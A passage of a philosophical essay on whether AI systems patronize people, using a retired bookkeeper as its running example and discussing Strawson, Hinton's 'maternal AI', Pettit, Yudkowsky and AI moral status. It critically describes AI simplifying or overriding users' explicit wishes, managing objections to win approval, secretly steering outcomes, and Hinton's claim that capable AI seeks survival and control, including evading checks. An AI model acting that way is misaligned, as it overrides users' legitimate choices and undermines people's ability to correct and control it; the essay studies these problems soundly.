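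This is good evidence that the model had inner states that carried information about its users and could change its answers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Invented users may be caricatures, which are easier to classify than real people, and the researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the user. They also changed the inner states deliberately, perhaps by more than a normal conversation would. The model is from 2023, so the figures may not apply to newer systems.

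The states Chen and colleagues found also aren't judgments of anyone's ability to reason. Education is a poor guide to how well someone reasons, and a model could connect low income with cheap flights without rating the traveler's intelligence. A state would count as a low estimate of the bookkeeper's ability only if it responded to evidence of what she understands and affected how the assistant treats her across subjects. Researchers could test this by changing the education setting and checking whether the model leaves the mathematics out of its answers about physics, tax and medicine. They could then check whether a good argument from the user leads the model to include the mathematics again.

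Some newer systems state their conclusions about users in words, which makes this easier to judge. For example, Zhao and colleagues' 2026 agent infers people's motives from how they use their computers. If an assistant recorded that the bookkeeper "struggles with tables" and then sent her single numbers instead of tables for a year, it would be hard to deny that it had something like an opinion of her.

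Connelly's second condition is a lack of the care that such a judgment requires. An assistant that can ask questions and reread old messages can do so more or less carefully, even if it doesn't decide how hard to look. Suppose its notes record that she kept accounts for a living, and it correctly answers "yes" if anyone asks whether she can read a repayment table. If it sends her the single figure anyway, it has ignored evidence it could have used. A clerk who did that would be careless. But if the assistant's training has made it simplify for everyone over seventy, whatever they say, the carelessness seems to be the company's.

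The third condition, attending to her as an agent, is the hardest to translate. Suppose she writes, "I want the interest listed separately because I'll have to pay tax on it." The assistant could take the word "tax" as a sign that she is the sort of person who understands money, or it could give her the separate figures because she has given a good reason for wanting them. One could test which it is doing by giving it a good argument in plain words and a bad one full of accounting terms. If only the accounting terms made it treat her as more capable, it would be responding to the type of person she seemed to be and ignoring her reasons.

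### Managing someone or reasoning with her

A system could pass that test while only predicting what she will say and do. This resembles Strawson's objective attitude, in which one manages a person instead of answering her. He contrasted it with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which people have when they take each other's goodwill or ill will personally. Someone with a wholly objective attitude can still fear or pity a person, and can talk or even negotiate with her, but can only pretend to reason with her.

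Strawson didn't think this attitude was always wrong. It may be the best way to deal with someone who has severe delusions, and people also adopt it temporarily for relief from the strain of involvement with others. A nurse near the end of a double shift might stop taking a patient's insults personally and focus on calming him down. The attitude is patronizing when someone adopts it toward a person whose reasons deserve an answer, as the assistant did when it treated the bookkeeper's instruction as a symptom of anxiety.

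An AI system presumably doesn't feel resentment or gratitude, but lacking those feelings doesn't amount to taking the objective attitude. A thermostat lacks them too, and it doesn't regard the people in the room as patients. If a language model has no attitudes at all, it doesn't have an objective one, so anyone who accuses it of managing people has already accepted that it can have something like an attitude.

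If attitudes are partly dispositions to respond in certain ways, systems could differ in that respect. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant that six years is too short for the loan, because a bakery oven takes longer than that to pay for itself. One assistant looks for the words most likely to make her drop the objection. Another checks the cost of the oven, then either changes the term or explains why she is mistaken. The second is at least outwardly reasoning with her, while the first is only managing her. Training a system to win approval could push it toward managing people, because a dropped objection looks much the same whether or not the system answered it.

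Monti would probably deny that even the second assistant reasons with the bookkeeper. He follows Habermas in distinguishing speech that aims at mutual understanding from speech that is only a means to a fixed end, and he thinks language models can't reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly. If he is right, the assistant can't take the attitude that Strawson contrasted with the objective one. But the difference between the two assistants still matters to the bookkeeper, because only the second lets her win by being right.

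### Who should apologize?

Suppose she loses patience and tells the assistant that it has no business deciding what she needs to worry about. Van der Rijt and colleagues would say she is appealing to something that can't recognize her authority. Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming an AI system can still have a point, because blame has several uses that don't require its target to understand or deserve it.

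They don't think those things include making the target suffer, since AI systems probably can't suffer and their suffering would do no good anyway. But blame might change a system's behavior if the system learns from complaints. It can also start a conversation among other people about what went wrong, much as people today discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders. It can show other people which side one is on, as when diners object to a robot waiter that serves white customers first. It can also change a relationship. In one of their examples, an AI butler starts searching for bargains when it should be planning the staff's work, and after several quarrels and unnecessary dismissals, the household stops relying on it.

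Altehenger and Menges also describe blame as protest, which puts on record that nobody should be treated this way. Protest is especially useful against patronizing treatment, because if the bookkeeper accepts the single figure without comment, other people may conclude from her silence that she couldn't have followed the table. The assistant doesn't have to understand her protest, since she can make it to her sister or the bank manager. This also avoids much of van der Rijt and colleagues' concern that pleading with a machine for recognition is debasing, because she would be complaining about the machine to people who can recognize her.

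Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming the system could also let its makers off too easily. They claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. Sometimes people should blame only the company, but in other cases no person is at fault, or someone needs support before anyone can find out who is at fault. For example, if a talking kiosk in a bank uses baby talk to an elderly customer, the man behind her in the queue can say at once that this is a ridiculous way to talk to her.

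An apology is different because whoever gives it must have done something wrong. If the assistant only seems patronizing, it owes the bookkeeper no apology, and its "I'm so sorry" also just imitates respect. The company may still owe her an apology if it gave her nobody else to complain to. Van der Rijt and colleagues point out that people who complain want sincere acknowledgment as well as a remedy, so a chatbot that offers the right refund with the right words still doesn't give them the acknowledgment. But the company would be apologizing for leaving her with a machine, not for patronizing her.

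If the company patronized her through the assistant, it owes her an apology. The assistant could deliver it, as a receptionist might, as long as somebody at the company means it. The company should probably also apologize to everyone else who got the same note. If its staff took all reasonable care, they might regret what happened and fix it without having anything to apologize for.

If the assistant patronized her in its own right, it should be the one to apologize, but it is unclear whether it could. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can ask for forgiveness. As a practical standard, Alberts and colleagues suggest that a system should say "sorry" only if it learns from the mistake. An assistant that apologizes warmly on Monday and sends another single figure on Tuesday fails this standard, even if only because it has no memory of Monday. To apologize better, the assistant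 would tell her what it got wrong, include the full schedule, and correct its user model. None of this would excuse the company if it had also been careless.

She would need some way to check that the assistant had changed its view of her. Alberts and colleagues propose showing users what a system has inferred about them so that they can dispute it. Chen and colleagues built something similar, a dashboard that shows the chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation and lets the user change each one. The nineteen people who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. However, most of them came from science or technology, and only two were over 35.

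Seeing the estimates could also be unpleasant, as the researchers recognized when they designed the dashboard. If the bookkeeper found herself listed under "some schooling", she could correct it in a few seconds, but she would again have to vouch for her competence before getting a proper answer.

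## Could a far more capable AI look after humanity without patronizing it?

A bookkeeper who is tired of her bank's AI assistant can take her savings to another bank. Suppose that, some decades later, AI systems far more capable than any person run the banks, hospitals and much of the government, and run them kindly and well. Because loans between relatives often end in quarrels and lost savings, the systems stop processing them. She objects, but every bank uses these systems, and she has no realistic way to live without a bank.

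She also can't find a human expert to take her side. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can ask another, but no economist is good enough to tell her whether the systems are wrong about family loans. She could ask a different AI system, but it may make the same mistakes if its developers trained it in a similar way.

The decision also binds everyone. A seat-belt law does too, but the legislators who pass it have to wear seat belts themselves. An AI system that bans family loans gives up nothing, because it has no relatives to lend to.

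### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, proposed in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He told an industry conference that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

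Hinton thinks that trying to keep AI submissive will fail. He warned that future systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy, according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He admitted that he didn't know how to build a caring AI. To the worry that such a system could rewrite its own code and stop caring, he answered that most mothers would never choose to turn off their maternal instincts, even if life would be easier without them (Zhao, 2025).

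Hinton's proposal is about survival, and someone who expects extinction may gladly put up with some condescension. But his comparison is awkward. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Choosing a baby's food isn't patronizing, because a baby can't choose, but a system that took the comparison literally would patronize every competent adult.

Hinton may only want AI to have a mother's concern, without her authority. A mother can love her adult son as much as she did when he was a baby without still managing his life. Hinton's talk of control is harder to interpret this way, since a baby has so little of it. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying but can't choose its pediatrician. People with that much influence over an AI could get it to respond when they suffered, but would have little say in what it did next.

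Parents also expect their children to grow up. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses Hinton's comparison, treating people as the parents of AI, and recommends that people gradually reduce their control as the AI develops. Hinton's version has no obvious point at which humanity would come of age, because the AI may keep improving faster than people do.

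The legal scholar Sherman Clark objects that parenting and replacement are not the only options. That seems plainly right, since people rely on lawyers and pilots who are much better than they are at something important but neither raise nor replace them. Hinton could reply that a pilot isn't more intelligent than the passengers in general, and that she answers to other people who understand flying. That would show that nobody has tried another arrangement with a far more intelligent agent, but it wouldn't rule one out.

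Others at the same conference proposed alternatives. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, wanted people and AI to form collaborative relationships. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. She added that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. Hinton might answer that people have to survive to have any dignity, but that reply works only if Clark is wrong about the options.

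TechCentral.ie reports a different objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who says that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. If he is right, the plan may fail, but that wouldn't affect whether a system that did look after people reliably would patronize them.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty, one neural network teaches another to care about them. The second network learns to give each action a score:

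acceptability = 1 − the least harm it can guarantee not to exceed after taking that action

The AI may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or among the highest-scoring ones if none reaches 0.5. It then chooses between them based on its own reward. A softer rule would multiply the reward by the score, but a large enough reward could then outweigh the harm of any action that scored above zero. For example, an action that scored 0.2 would beat a harmless one worth 3 once its reward passed 15. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes when they used the strict rule and were protected against later learning that would erase these judgments.

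Balogh has no general result on whether a system would choose to keep this mechanism, so Hinton's claim about mothers remains untested. The thirst world also includes few harms. The network can poison someone or fail to bring a drink in time, but giving people help they have refused doesn't count as a harm, so a system could be perfectly caring by this standard and still patronize everyone.

### The kindly master

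Suppose the systems lift their ban and let the bookkeeper lend whatever she likes. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom suggests she may still have a complaint. In an interview with Persuasion, he explains that for the Romans, being free meant having no master, and that their standard illustration was a slave with a kind master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that this slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows, because he can do as he likes only while the master permits it. A free person has secure legal protection over a standard range of choices, regardless of what anyone else wants her to do.

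*Freedom*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compares choices to doors. On a more familiar view, someone is free if the doors open when she pushes them. Pettit also requires that she not depend on a doorkeeper's goodwill. A doorkeeper can influence people without stopping them. The bookkeeper, for example, might give up on a second loan because she would rather not find out how the systems would respond.

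Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI. He argues that as long as a system could interfere in people's choices without reference to their interests, its benevolence wouldn't make them free, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God has some force, since many believers think God could interfere with anything they do, and few of them feel enslaved. But they also think God is perfectly good, whereas people may suspect that an AI was designed to serve its company's commercial interests.

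Domination and patronizing can occur separately, since a brutal master has no kindly manner and a condescending neighbor may have no power. They are connected because when an agent could stop the bookkeeper and doesn't, it appears to be giving her permission. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose challenge Pettit answers, thinks people's real objection to such relations is to being someone's inferior, which is close to the status account. If Kolodny is right, making the AI's power safe isn't enough, because people also need the standing to call the AI to account.

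A defender of benevolent AI could deny that it would be a master. A master's kindness is precarious because he can change his mind. If engineers fixed an AI's care so firmly that it couldn't act otherwise, people might depend on it as they depend on a bridge, which can collapse but has no will for them to please. But an AI that looks after humanity would have to judge what care requires in situations nobody foresaw, so people would depend on its judgment and on whoever had fixed its values.

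Pettit thinks some interference doesn't dominate people. A law interferes with them, but it needn't make them unfree if they can contest it and share control over it democratically. By analogy, the bookkeeper would be better off if she could appeal the loan ban to a court with the power to lift it, and if voters could replace the system or change its aims. Separate institutions could control its software, money and electricity, so that nobody could use the system to rule everyone else.

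These checks help only if the system can't remove them. If an AI could evade every check, people would keep their control only because it let them, just as a slave isn't free if his master lets him hold the key but could take it back at any time. That is a good reason to settle what such a system can do before anyone gives it the work. According to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, Hinton also wants a maternal AI to protect people against systems that don't care about them. Such a protector would probably need a great deal of power.

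### Living beside the Minds

People could have secure rights and still feel that little was left for them to do. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the Culture, a rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health, and superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and population centers. The Minds sometimes use people as pawns, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objects instead that they take over the role of main character. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds.

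Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who lets four children help him win a war he could win without them. The people of the Culture justify their comfortable lives by its good works among less advanced societies, but the Minds could do this work better and faster. He says the humans need to be needed, and the Minds don't need them.

An AI that invented jobs for people to make them feel needed would be patronizing them, even if they enjoyed the jobs. A father who lets his four-year-old daughter "help" fix the sink gives her a nice afternoon. But if she is thirty and he secretly loosens a pipe so that she can feel useful, she will be insulted when she finds out.

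Some readers of the essay thought people could live well beside the Minds. One pointed out that humans still play chess in competitions, although computers are better at it. Another recalled a composer in Banks's *Look to Windward* who asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it tells him that this takes nothing away from his achievement. The reader remembered a comparison with climbing a mountain when one could take a helicopter. A third reader said he wasn't going to be the main character anyway, so he didn't see why he should care. That objection is hard to answer, because the bookkeeper was probably never the best in town either, and this doesn't seem to have harmed her career.

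These replies work best for things people do partly for their own sake, like chess. They are weaker for a doctor who wants to cure people and finds that her patients would do better with a machine. Still, the machine would patronize her only if it did something like repeatedly sending her healthy people who pretended to be ill so that she would feel useful, not simply by being better at medicine.

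Yudkowsky would like humans to become more intelligent at a pace that suits them, and he wants superintelligences kept off their "playing field" in the meantime. One critic complained that he was only stating his intuitions. He replied that he didn't know what else an argument about such basic values could offer, apart from mental images that bring out those intuitions. So the essay may persuade only people who already share his preference.

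Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) considers two dangers of help from a much stronger agent. The help could be so effective that people's own choices no longer affect what happens, or people could trust it so completely that they stop trying. The essay illustrates the first danger with an AI that predicts someone will earn $999,750 and gives her $250 so that she has at least $1,000,000.

This looks like very little help. But if the AI had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Yudkowsky compares it with an AI that gives her a million whatever she does:

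| What she would earn | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives her four thousand times as much in the last case, yet it leaves her more control over the outcome, because every dollar she earns adds a dollar to the total. One could object that the first AI has already given her $250 and left, so if she stops working now, she will have only $250. Yudkowsky answers that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and given her more. A reader suggested putting it more simply by asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard.

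The nephew's bakery could be in the same position. Suppose an AI has decided that the bakery mustn't fail, and sends it customers whenever sales fall, without telling him. He thinks he has learned how to price bread. The AI may judge his talents accurately, and it hasn't overruled or insulted him. But it has managed him like a child playing shop, and the status account best explains his complaint.

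Yudkowsky suggests that a less harmful kind of help would be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes. People don't pray to gravity to spare their airplanes, because they know it has no exceptions. A system could offer cheap insurance to every bakery on published terms, and then leave this bakery alone. Another reader doubted that rules could capture what people want and still be simple. Yudkowsky answered that people can often predict a complicated judge because the judge thinks in similar ways to them, though he conceded that beings smarter than humans would be harder to predict.

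### If the AI had higher moral status

So far, the AI has been more capable than people but not more important. Some philosophers have asked whether greatly enhanced humans might have higher moral status than ordinary ones, and a similar argument could apply to AI:

1. People have higher moral status than mice because of certain mental capacities, such as the capacity to reason about how to live.
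2. An AI could have these capacities to a much greater degree than people do.
3. So an AI could have higher moral status than people.

Jeff McMahan takes seriously the possibility that beings with greater capacities than ours could have higher moral status. The view that greater capacities stop raising a being's status at exactly the human level is convenient for humans, which is a reason to be wary of it. Allen Buchanan replies that the status of persons depends on a threshold, so a being far above it has no more of that status than one just above it. Thomas Douglas thinks Buchanan's reply fails. He accepts that the existence of beings with higher status might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in some cases where it isn't now, but argues that this needn't make the overall distribution of protection worse, since the new beings would be protected too.

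Capability alone does not establish the second premise. A system could outperform every living economist without being conscious or having a life that can go well or badly, in which case it may have no moral status. People should also be wary of accepting an AI's own claims about its moral rank.

If the argument succeeded, an AI that condescended to people really could be coming down to a lower level, as people in 1750 thought a duke did. Part of the status account's objection would also fail, since people and the AI would no longer be equals. But the AI's higher status would mainly affect whose interests prevail when they conflict, such as who gets the last place in a lifeboat. It wouldn't make the bookkeeper worse at running her life. People make decisions for a pet mouse largely because it can't weigh them up itself, whereas she can. She would still be above the competence threshold that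 Wikler described, so an AI that treated her as if she were below it would still patronize her.

### Care without condescension

Companies already use the language of care to describe their AI systems. In *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* (July 2026), Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warned of "care-washing", the use of this language to disguise products that serve the company at users' expense. They want minimum standards, independent oversight and a real ability to opt out. They also point out that caring for people often means discouraging them from using a system, which few companies are eager to do.

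Green has also worked with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on an approach called Civic AI, which draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. The University of Oxford's *6-Pack of Care* lists Civic AI's principles as attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Responsiveness matters a lot here because it requires caregivers to find out how the other person has received their care.

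Tang (2026) describes how citizens worked out a package of recommendations on online scam ads that impersonated real people. 85 percent endorsed its core, and the rest said they could live with it. Tang says that such ads fell by 94 percent within a year and that the AI didn't decide for the citizens. This is an organizer's own account, and the drop may have had other causes. But it shows one way AI can help a large group make a decision without taking it over.

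An AI that looked after people without patronizing them would have to give its reasons. If some were too complicated for anyone to follow, it could make predictions that people can check, or offer its conclusion only as advice. For example, if it proposed banning loans between family members, it could publish how many go unpaid and how many families quarrel over them, and let people decide whether that is bad enough to justify a ban.

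It would also have to honor refusals. This is simple when the bookkeeper turns down advice about her own savings, but she can't opt out alone from a decision about where a country stores its nuclear waste. People would have to accept or refuse that kind of decision together, perhaps by a vote, and some would get an outcome they had refused. Democracies already have this problem, which is more tolerable when the losing side can campaign again and the winners also have to live with the result.

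The system would have to be accountable to the people it cares for as well as to its maker. The maternal model is least helpful here, because babies can't dismiss their mothers. The bookkeeper needs to be able to complain to someone who has the power to change what the system does.

Finally, people would need room to fail. An AI could reasonably prevent a failure that nobody would recover from, such as the release of an engineered plague. But people, not the AI, should decide in advance which dangers justify stopping them. The risk of a bakery going bankrupt shouldn't be one of them, even if the owner could lose £30,000 of an aunt's savings.
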